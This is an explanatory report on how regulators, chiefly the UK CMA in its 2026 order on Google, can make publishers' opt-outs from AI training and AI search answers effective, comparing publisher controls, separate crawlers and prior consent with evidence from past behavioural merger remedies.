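# Can regulators make publishers' opt-outs from AI training and AI search answers effective?

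## How AI systems use web content and what an opt-out can stop

An AI opt-out is an instruction by which a website withholds its content from a specified AI use that would otherwise go ahead. Publishers mostly want to refuse two uses. One is training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters using a large body of text. The other is AI answers, in which a search engine or chatbot draws on web pages to answer a question. Publishers who refuse both generally still want search engines to list and link to their pages, because search brings them readers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so the term covers a plumber with a website as well as a national newspaper.

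Google is at the centre of the dispute because it handles more than 90 per cent of general searches in the UK, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), and now places AI-written answers inside its search engine. AI Overviews are summaries that appear among the results, and AI Mode is a version of search that replies to questions at length. In June 2026 Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* put monthly users at over 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and over one billion for AI Mode. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI, and most of that order took effect on 3 December 2026. The effect of such an order depends partly on the points between publication and AI answer at which a publisher's refusal can take hold.

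### One article's path

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council has banned a common weedkiller from its parks. Before any search engine can list the report, an automated program called a crawler has to visit the page and copy it. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to figures cited in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the regulator's final decision. Google's image crawler accounted for 3.3 per cent and its remaining crawlers for 4.3 per cent.

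The newspaper can refuse at this point with robots.txt, a file on its site that asks named crawlers to stay out of all or part of the site. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Google says its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect the file when they crawl automatically, but other companies' records vary. Blocking Googlebot prevents all the later steps, at least for pages it has not already copied.

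If the newspaper lets Googlebot in, Google adds the report to its index, the store of pages it consults when someone searches. A "noindex" tag in the page's code keeps the report out of the index. Googlebot has to fetch the page to see the tag, so it will miss the tag if the newspaper also blocks the crawler.

The next step is ranking. When someone searches for the weedkiller ban, Google orders the matching pages and shows the report as a title, a link and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The newspaper can remove the snippet with a "nosnippet" tag, or use related tags to cap its length or exclude particular passages.

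Google may also use its copy of the report for training. Once training ends, the model no longer needs the text, because the report's contribution is spread across the model's parameters as very small adjustments. An opt-out therefore affects only future training. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content already in its models, and the CMA accepted that the training control would not require it to. If Google trained a model on the weedkiller report in spring and the newspaper opted out in summer, the report's contribution would stay in that model.

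Google-Extended, which Google introduced in 2023, is the control that governs this step. It is a label in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still visit the site, and Google applies the site's preference to the pages they collect. The label covers the training of Google's Gemini models and the use of pages to support answers in two places outside search, the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, a Google service for businesses that build on its models (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt label against AI training, which Google aims to support in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

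Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of text for a particular job, such as writing search summaries. Publishers told the CMA that if the order did not cover fine-tuning, Google could rely on it wherever a site had refused to let its pages support live answers. Google objected that it also used fine-tuned models for tasks such as ranking, and that gaps in their training text could make it worse at judging the relevance of the withheld pages. It later confirmed that it could exclude content withheld through Google-Extended from the fine-tuning of models used only to write AI search answers.

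The last step, grounding, happens when a user asks a question. The system retrieves pages and gives them to the model to base its answer on. In Google's own example, which PPC Land reproduces, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model turns this into several related searches, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's ordinary ranking systems then pull suitable pages from the search index, and the model uses them to write a reply with links. The newspaper's report on the council ban could easily appear in the second search, though the user never asked about the council.

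According to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, a page can serve as a supporting link in AI Overviews or AI Mode only if Google has indexed it and may show a snippet from it. The noindex and nosnippet tags, which predate AI Overviews, therefore also keep a page out of AI answers. Google-Extended does not keep a page out of AI Overviews or AI Mode.

Since June 2026, Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, has offered a more direct control. An owner can include a site in AI search features, exclude it, or let it inherit the setting of a larger site to which it belongs. Google promises on the setting's help page, *Search generative AI control*, that exclusion removes the site's links from these features and ends the use of its text for grounding, usually within a day or two of the control going live. Google also states that the setting does not affect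 training, and it may still use excluded pages within search to understand the language of queries and of the web. An owner can apply the setting to a whole domain or to a directory within it. Control over single pages is due by 3 March 2027.

Each instrument therefore bears differently on the things a publisher cares about:

| Control | Where it acts | Ordinary search listing | AI answers in Google Search | Training of Google's models |
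|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Crawling | Lost, or a bare link | Out | Googlebot collects nothing new |
| noindex | Indexing | Lost | Out | No stated effect |
| nosnippet | Display | Title without text | Out | No stated effect |
| Google-Extended | After crawling | Unchanged | Still in | Out of future training |
| Search Console "exclude" setting | Grounding and display in AI features | Unchanged, by Google's account | Out | No effect |

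None of these rows gives a publisher an ordinary listing with no AI answers and no training, which is probably what it wants. To get this, the newspaper has to combine the last two controls, one in a file on its own server and the other in an account with Google.

Some AI products also collect pages outside this sequence. A fetcher makes a single request on a user's behalf, while a crawler visits pages across the web on its own schedule. In March 2026, Google added Google-Agent, the name its AI agents use when they visit websites and carry out tasks for users, according to the *Changelog* for its crawling documentation. Google's promise about robots.txt, quoted above, concerns automatic crawls.

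### Why Google is the hard case

Googlebot collects pages for a single index, which Google uses for both its list of search links and the AI answer above it. A site that wants to appear in the links but not in the AI answer therefore has no separate crawler to block.

Google defended this arrangement by telling site owners that AI is "integral to how Search functions", so the rules they address to Googlebot are the right control. It had held that position since before AI Overviews existed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* reports that when Google-Extended appeared in 2023, a Google spokesperson said site owners should keep using Googlebot rules and noindex to manage their content in search, including in the experimental AI answers of the time.

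Until June 2026, every way of leaving AI Overviews also weakened or removed a page's listing in ordinary search. Blocking Googlebot or adding noindex meant giving up the listing. The nosnippet tag let the page keep its place but removed the text beneath its title. GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews*, a guide from a search consultancy, calls the tag "a big hammer" and expects it to reduce clicks. That is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but a bare title seems unlikely to attract more readers than a title with a description.

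Other companies give sites more control. The Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, pointed out to the CMA that Microsoft and OpenAI operate separate crawlers. Where one crawler gathers pages for training and another gathers them for search, a site can use robots.txt to block the first and allow the second. The site can also see in its server records which of the two has visited. A newspaper that blocks all of a chatbot company's crawlers still keeps its Google listing.

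However, separate crawlers for training and search give publishers only limited control over AI answers. Chatbots largely combine web search and AI answers in one product, so a site that admits a chatbot's search crawler has also agreed to grounding. Publishers want to appear in Google's search links without appearing in its AI answers, and separating training from search does not by itself allow this. Google would need one crawler for links and another for AI, an arrangement known as crawler separation.

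Google took the other route and built a switch inside its own systems. On 28 January 2026, the day the CMA opened its consultation, the company said that it was "exploring" an opt-out for AI search features. In February one of its executives called the work a "huge engineering project", because it had to keep pages out of AI answers while leaving them indexed and ranked as usual. By March Google was "developing" the control, and on 3 June, the day of the CMA's order, it began testing it with some UK sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's notice that all websites worldwide had the control from 31 August. The control went from exploration to a working test in about four months. Google may have already done much of the work, but the dates make it hard to believe that the regulator had little influence. The CMA treated Google's plans as a sign that the controls would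 not be very onerous to build.

### Behavioural and structural remedies

Competition authorities have two broad ways to deal with a powerful firm. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, typically by making it sell part of its business. The buyer then has its own reasons to compete, and the authority can largely step back. A behavioural remedy leaves ownership alone and tells the firm how to act, for example by requiring it to supply certain rivals, offer users a choice or stop favouring its own service. The firm keeps whatever motive and means it had to do otherwise, so somebody has to watch it for as long as the order lasts. The UK order on Google, which runs until October 2030, is behavioural. It is a conduct requirement, a type of order that places "rules on how a firm conducts itself", according to the CMA's short summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*. Crawler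 separation would also be behavioural in the usual sense, since Google would still own its search engine, its models and both crawlers, although Google told the regulator it would be an "extreme structural remedy". It does resemble a structural remedy in one way, because publishers would refuse access on their own servers instead of through Google's systems, and so would depend less on Google's word. The CMA rejected crawler separation because it expected better controls to cost materially less.

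### Four tests of an opt-out

An opt-out can fail in four separate ways, so there are four questions to ask of any of them.

1. Does it cover the use? By Google's account, Google-Extended has always done what the company said it would do, and it has never kept a page out of AI Overviews. A publisher who took it for a general refusal of AI was mistaken about its scope. The same question applies to text that reaches a company by another route, such as a dataset that somebody else compiled.

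2. Does the company obey it? With a crawler, a publisher can check its server records. The Search Console control offers no such evidence, because Googlebot calls in the same way whether a site is in or out. The newspaper can look for its links in AI answers, but a missing link does not prove that Google left the text unused, and nobody outside the company can watch it select training material.

3. Can a publisher use it without penalty? The UK order forbids Google to push sites down the ordinary results because they opted out. Harder cases lie at the edges. In Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI Search features means now*, one specialist in news search suggests that excluded publishers will probably also vanish from Top Stories, Google's panel of news links, wherever that panel sits inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed this. If he is right, it is debatable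 whether the loss is a penalty or simply what leaving AI features means.

4. Does it change the outcome for publishers and readers? Google still answers the question about weeds after the newspaper has withdrawn, using other sites, and it warns owners that what remains "may appear similar to yours". If a rival has rewritten the story of the council's ban, the reader gets much the same answer and the newspaper loses its link. The CMA hopes for more than this, including a stronger hand for publishers in negotiating payment. That would require enough of them to withhold material that Google cannot easily replace.

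## What studies of past behavioural remedies found

The UK order on Google is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. The nearest evidence comes from merger control. When an authority expects a merger to harm competition, it can block the deal or allow it on conditions. Structural conditions usually require a divestiture, the sale of part of the business. Behavioural conditions, which American writers often call conduct remedies, restrict how the merged company acts. Economists and the authorities themselves have reviewed some of these deals and generally found that behavioural conditions worked less well than divestitures, although the numbers behind that finding are weaker than they look.

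### What happened after the mergers

In *Merger Remedies* (2016), Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, combined about 50 studies of individual mergers, covering some 120 price changes for particular products. Most studies of this kind use difference-in-differences, which estimates a merger's effect by taking the change in the merging firms' prices and subtracting the change, over the same period, in the prices of similar products that the merger did not affect. Kwoka then checked public records to see which remedy, if any, the authority had imposed. A fully effective remedy would have left no price rise. Prices rose by 7.2 per cent on average across all the mergers, by 7.1 per cent where the authority had required a divestiture, and by 16.0 per cent where it had relied on a conduct remedy.

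Those averages rest on very few cases. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, counted six mergers with divestitures and four with conduct remedies. Kwoka had by then conceded that three cases did not belong in the sample, because the original studies had not analysed the remedy. Removing one of them lowered the divestiture figure from 7.0 to 5.6 per cent. Kwoka also gave every estimate equal weight, however imprecise, and published no standard errors, which would show how much the averages could vary by chance. With only four conduct cases, the gap between 7 and 16 per cent could be largely due to chance. Vita was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies whose remedies Kwoka was criticising, but that does not affect the count.

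European figures look better for remedies as a whole. Researchers at the University of East Anglia applied Kwoka's method to 27 mergers in the EU. By Kwoka's account, they found that prices rose by 5.1 per cent after mergers that authorities had cleared and by only 0.6 per cent after mergers with remedies. He gives no separate figure for conduct remedies. The EU says it prefers structural remedies, so the good result probably owes more to divestitures than to conduct remedies.

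When the FTC (2017) announced a study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012, it called its own process generally effective. Its acting chairman described sales of ongoing businesses, which are again divestitures rather than behavioural remedies, as "particularly successful". An earlier study by FTC staff, from 1999, found that the divested assets had stayed in the market in 75 per cent of cases, but according to Kwoka it did not evaluate the effect on competition. An opt-out could pass a similar test by existing and functioning, even if nothing changed for publishers.

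The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023), which covers 23 past cases, is the best source of detail on how behavioural remedies go wrong. CMA staff, and outside consultants for the latest five cases, studied what had happened and interviewed the people involved. The CMA chose a mixture of apparent successes and failures and chose to over-represent less common remedies. Even so, 17 of the 23 cases involved a divestiture, so the behavioural evidence comes from only a handful of cases. The consultants, Aldwych Partners and NOCON, put the total number of remedies under the UK's 2002 merger law at nearly 270.

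From these cases the CMA concluded that behavioural remedies carry significantly higher risks than structural ones and take more work, especially in monitoring afterwards. It grouped the risks under four heads:

- Specification: the authority cannot describe the required conduct clearly enough to check it.
- Circumvention: the firm finds another way to the same end. If an authority caps prices in a market where firms bid for contracts, for instance, bids may settle around the cap.
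- Distortion: the rule itself upsets the market. A price cap can win customers for the firm it restrains and put off new entrants.
- Monitoring and enforcement: a clear rule still fails if nobody checks it.

Divestitures have also failed. After the dairy company Müller took over part of its rival Dairy Crest, the firm that received the divested business left the market. The CMA is therefore comparing divestiture, an imperfect remedy, with behavioural remedies, which are riskier. A study of completed mergers, summarised on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026), similarly found that remedies often achieved less than intended, particularly when they came late or depended on behavioural promises.

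### Why firms get round conduct orders

The usual explanation starts with incentives, because a conduct order requires a firm to pass up profit it could still make. Kwoka and Moss (2011), in *Behavioral Merger Remedies*, expected such a firm to "crowd the boundaries" of the order and look for other ways to get the same result. They pointed to the Bell telephone companies, which spent many years trying to loosen restrictions that a 1984 settlement placed on their lines of business.

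Google has a comparable motive. An internal Google presentation from 2024, which became public during the US government's antitrust case over search, laid out a range of controls the company might offer publishers. According to *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026), the presentation recommended a control that left out grounding, so that Google could make money from grounding later. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, were commenting on the CMA's draft order.

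That motive probably gets stronger as more publishers opt out. Google would lose almost nothing by honouring the opt-outs of a few small sites, but if most national newspapers opted out, its answers about the news would get worse and it would gain more from a loophole. Good compliance in the first months, when few publishers have used the control, would therefore be weak evidence of good compliance later.

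The firm also knows more than the regulator. In 2010 the US Department of Justice (DOJ) allowed Ticketmaster, the dominant seller of concert tickets, to merge with the promoter Live Nation, but forbade the merged company to punish venues that bought ticketing from a rival. The order did not count "pursuing a more advantageous deal" with a competing venue as retaliation. If a venue switches its ticketing and then receives fewer concerts, the company can say that another venue offered better terms, and the DOJ did not see how staff made the decision. Kwoka and Moss thought that agencies in this position end up deferring to the firm's explanation. A regulator would face the same difficulty if a newspaper opted out and then fell in Google's results, because rankings change for many reasons.

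An order also cannot foresee everything. In 2011 the DOJ let Google buy ITA, whose software powered flight searches on many travel sites, subject to five years of purely behavioural conditions. Google had to keep licensing the software on fair terms, keep rivals' confidential information away from its own flight business, and set up a website for complaints. Within months of the settlement, it launched its own flight search using ITA's technology. Kwoka and Moss found the order's exceptions and provisos hard to interpret, though they wrote too early to know how it worked out.

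Google can change search faster than the CMA can change its rules, because the CMA would have to gather evidence and consult first. Cooper and Arnao noted that Google has already experimented with AI that reorganises the results page and rewrites headlines. Neither feature is an AI Overview, so each raises the question of whether the wording of the rules covers it.

Supervision is expensive as well. The US energy and communications regulators spent close to 15 per cent of their 2010 budgets on oversight and enforcement, and competition authorities lack those regulators' staff and powers. Makan Delrahim, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division from 2017, argued that it was not organised for such work, ProMarket reported. When the DOJ asked a judge in 2011 to approve its conditions on Comcast's venture with NBCUniversal, its lawyers conceded at the hearing that "we can't enforce this decree".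 Rivals with complaints would have to go to arbitration.

Authorities therefore rely heavily on affected firms to report breaches. Kwoka and Moss noted that these firms may keep quiet because complaining could harm their dealings with the company, or because they have accepted a private settlement. Few publishers can risk a dispute with the company that sends them their readers.

### Why authorities still accept them, and when they work

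US policy on merger remedies has swung back and forth. The DOJ's 2004 guide preferred structural remedies and warned that conduct remedies were easier to circumvent. Its 2011 guide dropped the preference, and Kwoka and Moss complained that the DOJ offered no evidence for the change. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018) described a growing use of conduct remedies in the Obama years, which Delrahim then set out to reverse. Jonathan Kanter, a later head of the division, also distrusted divestitures. Kwoka's *Revisiting Structural Remedies* quotes him as preferring, in most cases, to block a harmful merger. Kwoka and Waller's *Fix It or Forget It* argues that the agencies should accept no conduct remedies.

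The best argument for conduct remedies is that merging companies sometimes have nothing they could sensibly sell. Kwoka gives the example of two airlines whose networks overlap on a few routes. A buyer could not run one of those routes profitably without the rest of a network. A merger between a supplier and its customer may also bring savings that a divestiture would destroy. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, urged the CMA to be more flexible because divestiture can be impractical or disproportionate in such cases. The CMA has consulted on changing its approach. Even Kwoka and Moss thought a conduct remedy could be worth having if the alternative was no action.

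This last argument applies to publishers better than the others do. Google was not proposing a merger that the CMA could block, and even a requirement to separate its crawlers would have been a rule of conduct.

The studies broadly agree on what helps. Kwoka expects conduct remedies to do better with simple, standardised products, separately run business units, outside monitors and technology that does not change too quickly. The CMA found from its cases that slow and predictable change, a regulated industry and an outside monitor improved the odds of success. In three cases, a credible threat of harsher measures gave the firms a reason to make the agreed remedy work.

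Monitors and threats of harsher remedies have limits, however. Electro Rent, a company that hires out test equipment, twice broke temporary rules during a merger inquiry even though a monitoring trustee was in place. Once, it consulted the trustee about ending a lease but did not get the CMA's consent, and the CMA fined it. In another case the CMA had a harsher remedy in reserve but doubted that it would have used it, because changing course after a long sale process was also risky.

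The case for limiting how long an order lasts is more mixed. The CMA considers that an order is more likely to go wrong the longer it lasts, and its reviews of old remedies support this. In its *Strategic review of CMA markets remedies*, the CMA (2026) reconsidered orders and undertakings that followed inquiries into whole markets. Of the 31 it decided on 4 November, it ended 23, including undertakings on opium derivatives from 1989 and on impulse ice cream from 2000, kept six and amended two. In its *Strategic review of merger remedies 2025* (2025), it released old remedies in all 37 cases under review. These reviews show that conduct orders outlast the circumstances they were made for, but not whether the orders worked while they were current.

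A short term also has drawbacks. Kwoka and Moss feared that five years of protection in the ITA case would not be long enough for new competitors to establish themselves, and that existing competitors might cut investment as the end approached. The UK order on Google, which expires in October 2030, lasts slightly less than five years. A short order may suit fast-moving technology, but a publisher deciding whether to build its business around the opt-out has to consider what happens after the order expires.

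### What the studies cannot show

Nearly all this evidence concerns mergers, and most of the measured outcomes are prices. Google doesn't charge readers or most publishers for search. No merger study measures whether publishers can refuse AI uses, keep their traffic and perhaps negotiate payment, which is what matters here.

The studies also give little evidence of how much difference the remedies themselves made. Kwoka compares prices after a merger with a remedy to an estimate of prices without the merger, so his figures can't show what would have happened if the same merger had gone through with a different remedy or none. The CMA's case studies rely on participants' recollections, which help explain how a remedy failed but are a poor basis for estimating the size of its effect.

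Authorities also do not assign remedies at random. They tend to use conduct remedies when a divestiture is hard, as in networks and vertical mergers. Any remedy might struggle in those deals, which would make conduct remedies look worse than they are. Conduct remedies could instead look better than they are if authorities save them for cases where they expect little harm. Four cases are too few to tell which bias is present.

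Cooper and Arnao report a consensus that choice screens, which let users pick a search engine or browser, have not altered European markets on their own. They add that businesses struggle to use the unstructured data that consumers bring from other services. Like the publisher opt-out, choice screens and data transfers depend on someone choosing to use them. So did the Ticketmaster order, in which the DOJ made the company license its ticketing platform to AEG, a rival promoter, in the hope of creating a competitor. AEG was slow to start and then turned to a start-up's technology instead. Publishers, unlike consumers, have a commercial reason to pay attention, so opt-outs may work better than choice screens have.

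### Predictors of success

The evidence supports some predictors better than others. This list runs roughly from the best supported to the least, and the last three rest more on reasoning and single examples than on any pattern across cases. A conduct order has a better chance when:

1. The product changes slowly, or the authority can revise the order about as fast as the firm can revise the product.
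2. An independent monitor can see inside the firm, and the firm cannot treat the monitor's advice as permission.
3. The firm believes that failure would bring a remedy it would like less, and that the authority would really impose it.
4. The duty is simple, and outsiders can see whether the firm has kept it. Cooper and Arnao wanted publisher controls to cover uses that publishers can observe, such as how their text appears on the results page, because nobody outside Google can check training or grounding.
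5. The people whom the order is meant to help have good reason to use it, and enough of them do.
6. Affected firms can complain without endangering their business with the company.
7. The authority has said in advance what result would count as success. Cooper and Arnao asked the CMA for such benchmarks in its proposed rules on choosing a search engine, so that it would judge the effects as well as formal compliance.

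## Choosing between publisher controls, separate crawlers and prior consent

A regulator that wants to let publishers refuse AI uses can choose between three main kinds of order. It can make the company offer publishers controls, as the CMA did with Google. It can make the company use a separate crawler for AI, which publishers can then block themselves. Or it can forbid the company to use a page in AI until the publisher has consented or signed a licence.

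| | Controls run by the company | Separate crawlers | Prior consent or licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The company builds a switch and the publisher sets it | The company runs a second crawler and the publisher blocks it | The company asks and the publisher answers |
| A site whose owner does nothing | In | In | Out |
| What outsiders can see | Whether the site's links appear in AI answers | Which crawler visited, and when | Whether the company holds an agreement |
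| Main cost | Engineering within existing systems | Crawling and storing pages twice | Asking every site, and AI answers with fewer sources |
| Likeliest evasion | Applying the switch narrowly, out of sight | Passing the search crawler's copies to AI systems | Making consent the price of something the publisher needs |

### How the CMA reached its choice

The CMA may impose a conduct requirement only if it is proportionate, and it must choose the least onerous of several options that would work equally well. Cost therefore decided the matter only because the CMA thought publisher controls and separate crawlers would work about equally well.

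In its January 2026 consultation, the CMA considered a proposal for Google to use separate crawlers for search indexing, for training and fine-tuning, and for grounding or summaries. It thought this could work if the order also stopped Google from recombining what the crawlers had collected. In its final decision in June, the CMA called separate crawlers and publisher controls "comparably effective" and chose controls as the more proportionate option.

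Many publishers and trade bodies had told the CMA that controls would be less effective than separate crawlers. They argued that with separate crawlers a publisher could see what Google was collecting for each purpose and would not have to trust Google to follow its preferences. Some added that separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and with marketplaces where publishers sell access to their content. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, thought controls more complicated than separate crawlers. It has a commercial interest because it sells tools for managing crawlers. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, reported that participants at a CMA roundtable in February had doubted whether an opt-out would work, and that several wanted separate crawlers.

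The CMA replied that publishers did not need the extra data and that separating the crawlers would still require monitoring inside Google. For example, if the local newspaper with the weedkiller story blocks Google's AI crawler but allows its search crawler, the story will still be in Google's search index. If the software that writes AI answers can read that index, the block does not keep the story out of those answers, and the newspaper cannot tell from its server records whether the software has that access.

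The CMA is right about this, but compliance would probably be easier to check with separate crawlers than with publisher controls. With separate crawlers, an inspector would mainly need to know whether any AI system can read the search index. With publisher controls, AI systems read that index all the time, so the inspector has to establish that they skip the right pages in every feature and after every change of setting. Separate crawlers also let a site enforce its refusal, because its server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, can block the AI crawler.

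Even with separate crawlers, someone would have to decide which systems count as search, because Google uses generative models for tasks such as ranking. Google would have an incentive to classify new features as search. Separate crawlers also would not stop Google from demoting sites that block its AI crawler.

The CMA's reply depends on good monitoring, but its final order provides for weaker monitoring than its draft did. In January it proposed that an independent expert carry out an initial audit, including deliberate attempts to find withheld content in AI answers, citing publishers' lack of trust in Google. Google objected that an outside audit would be inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA dropped the requirement in June and will rely at first on Google's implementation plan and compliance reports. It can still commission an independent report later. If both designs need somebody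 to check what happens inside Google, omitting the independent audit does more harm under the design where publishers can see less for themselves.

### What a second crawler would cost

Google estimated the direct cost of separation at over £150 million a year, averaged over five years. This covered a separate index, the systems to fill it, rules on which products could read it, and running a second crawler. Google also claimed costs for diverting staff from improving its models and for retraining those models on the separately collected data, citing estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training a model. It told the CMA to treat all its figures as directional only.

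The CMA did not rely on the indirect costs, and the claimed cost of retraining looks avoidable because an order could apply only to future training, as the CMA's own training control does.

One of the CMA's two rough checks on direct costs covered websites, which would have to serve some pages twice. The CMA assumed that crawling would rise by 30 per cent, roughly the size of OpenAI's crawling relative to Googlebot's, and estimated that the extra data transfer would cost £25 million to £50 million a year or more. The lower figure corresponds to Google fetching an extra 30 million gigabytes a month at 12 cents a gigabyte, which is Google's list price for small quantities. Large sites may well pay less. Google had put the cost to websites and their hosts in the hundreds of millions, but its estimate included a chilling effect on innovation.

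The other check put Google's electricity costs at £30 million to £45 million a year. The CMA started from emissions data published by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and scaled up the electricity use about 15,000 times to allow for Google's greater volume of crawling and for images and code as well as text. The CMA called the method highly illustrative, and it is hard to put much weight on the estimate.

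Publishers and Cloudflare attacked the cost case from several directions. Their arguments vary in strength:

- *Google already runs several crawlers.* This is true but proves little. The CMA answered that the others are far smaller than Googlebot, so they give no guide to the cost of crawling the whole web twice.
- *Separation would not raise the load on websites much.* DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and Guardian Media Group both said this of their own sites. The CMA accepted that the cost per site would be small, but Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages, so the total would not be.
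- *A site could reduce its load by blocking the AI crawler.* Cloudflare is right about sites that block it. Sites that want both search and AI traffic would still serve pages twice, when a single crawler would have no reason to call twice.
- *Google would not need to duplicate all its infrastructure.* This could well cut the bill. The CMA thought that the duplicated crawling might be enough on its own to make separation dearer.

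The CMA was right that a publisher control would cost Google less than separate crawlers. Google said the same, and no respondent's argument shows otherwise. The size of the gap is much less certain, which would matter if separation were the better remedy. The CMA judged the benefits of its order to be "potentially very large". If separate crawlers secured those benefits more reliably, an extra £150 million a year would not obviously be too much for Google to pay.

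Some other respondents shared Google's view of proportionality, including Microsoft, even though it runs separate crawlers itself. A company may find separation worthwhile and still oppose a law that requires it, perhaps because the requirement could later apply to it too.

On balance, controls were a reasonable choice for the CMA's first order. They built on systems that Google already had, and publishers got a working switch within months. But the rest of the CMA's reasoning depends on its finding of equal effectiveness, which is the weakest step. The CMA has promised further measures if they are needed to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. It did not name separate crawlers as a fallback, so Google has less to fear if the controls fall short.

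### Asking first

Publisher controls and separate crawlers both leave a site in AI answers until its owner objects. A duty to obtain prior consent, or opt-in, would keep the site out until its owner agrees. Google would then have to persuade a plumber who has never opened Search Console to opt in. For owners like him, the default probably matters more than anything else in the order.

DMG Media asked the CMA for an opt-in of this kind, comparing it with the consent that publishers must seek from their own users under data protection law. It wanted separate consent for each product, so that Google could not bundle them. Corint Media, which manages press publishers' rights in Germany, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web said that publishers had let Google crawl their sites so that it could show and link to their pages, and that generative AI went beyond that purpose.

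Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen went further in their response and proposed mandatory licensing. They pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which let press publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. In their view, Google's much stronger bargaining position had undermined that right. This is a good argument against relying on opt-outs, but it also weakens the case for prior consent. Publishers already had a right to refuse and struggled to use it because they could not risk falling out with Google.

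Shaping Competition in the Digital Age described the problem as "compelled consent". A publisher agrees because it needs something else that the company controls, in this case its place in search. If Google could make AI consent a condition of an ordinary search listing, nearly every newspaper would consent, and requiring an opt-in would change nothing. An opt-in therefore needs the same ban on tying as an opt-out. With that ban, a national newspaper with a legal department would do about equally well under either. The choice matters mostly for small sites, which tend to keep the default.

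The CMA left proposals for prior consent out of its order. It said that its requirement addressed Google's power in search and was separate from the government's continuing work on AI and copyright. The final decision compared the costs and effects of separate crawlers but not those of prior consent, so the CMA did not show that prior consent would work less well or cost more.

Requiring prior consent may cost more than letting publishers opt out. The CMA expected AI answers to continue to work despite opt-outs because Google's index is so large that it usually contains a substitute. If silence meant refusal, there would be far fewer substitutes. The CMA estimates that even a few extra seconds of searching on affected queries could cost UK users millions of pounds a year. Many small businesses would also disappear from AI answers without choosing to, including some that would have liked the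 publicity.

The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, warned of two tiers of obligation, in which Google would need consent for grounding while its rivals were bound only by copyright law. Google made a similar complaint about the draft order. The objection is stronger against an opt-in rule than an opt-out rule. An opt-out rule would require roughly what OpenAI and Microsoft already do with their crawlers, whereas no large AI company asks every site for permission first. Requiring consent only from news publishers would be much less of a burden, since Google would have far fewer owners to ask, but the regulator would then have to decide who counts as a news publisher.

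### How other authorities have approached the choice

An American court considered a publisher opt-out before the CMA did and declined to order one. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. On 2 September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead imposed several behavioural remedies, including a ban on exclusive contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025).

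According to PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands*, the judge sympathized with publishers, describing them as "caught between a rock and a hard place", but ordered no change. Digiday summed up the result for website owners as "no new say" over Google's use of their content.

The nature of the case probably explains much of this. The violation in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) was a set of contracts in which Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. Google's dealings with websites were a side issue. The CMA could write rules for Google's future conduct without proving a violation, because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having strategic market status, a position of entrenched power in a digital market. The American decision therefore shows how hard it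 is to obtain an opt-out through a lawsuit about something else, but it is poor evidence that opt-outs do not work.

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had broken EU competition rules by using content from publishers and YouTube for AI. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes two possible abuses: imposing unfair terms on publishers and creators, and giving Google privileged access to content that developers of rival AI models lack. The Commission suspected that publishers had not been appropriately compensated and could not refuse the use of their content, according to *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) by SCL, a British technology law society. An opt-out would let publishers refuse, but it would address compensation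 only if they could use it to bargain.

Google announced its Search Console control in June 2026, giving the Commission a possible solution to assess. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in one AI search. The publishers' answers could decide the case, and Google could face a fine if its proposal falls short, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

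These questions concern whether publishers use the opt-out, whereas the CMA mostly compared what each design would allow publishers to do. Use matters because, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, publishers can either let Google summarise their reporting or opt out and risk losing visibility in the part of the page that readers see first. Separate crawlers would leave them with the same dilemma. If the replies show that few publishers are willing to take that risk, the Commission would have little reason to prefer one technical design over another and more reason to look at compensation.

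The case was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups joined it with their own complaint. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that they offered evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. A fine could reach 10 per cent of Google's global annual revenue.

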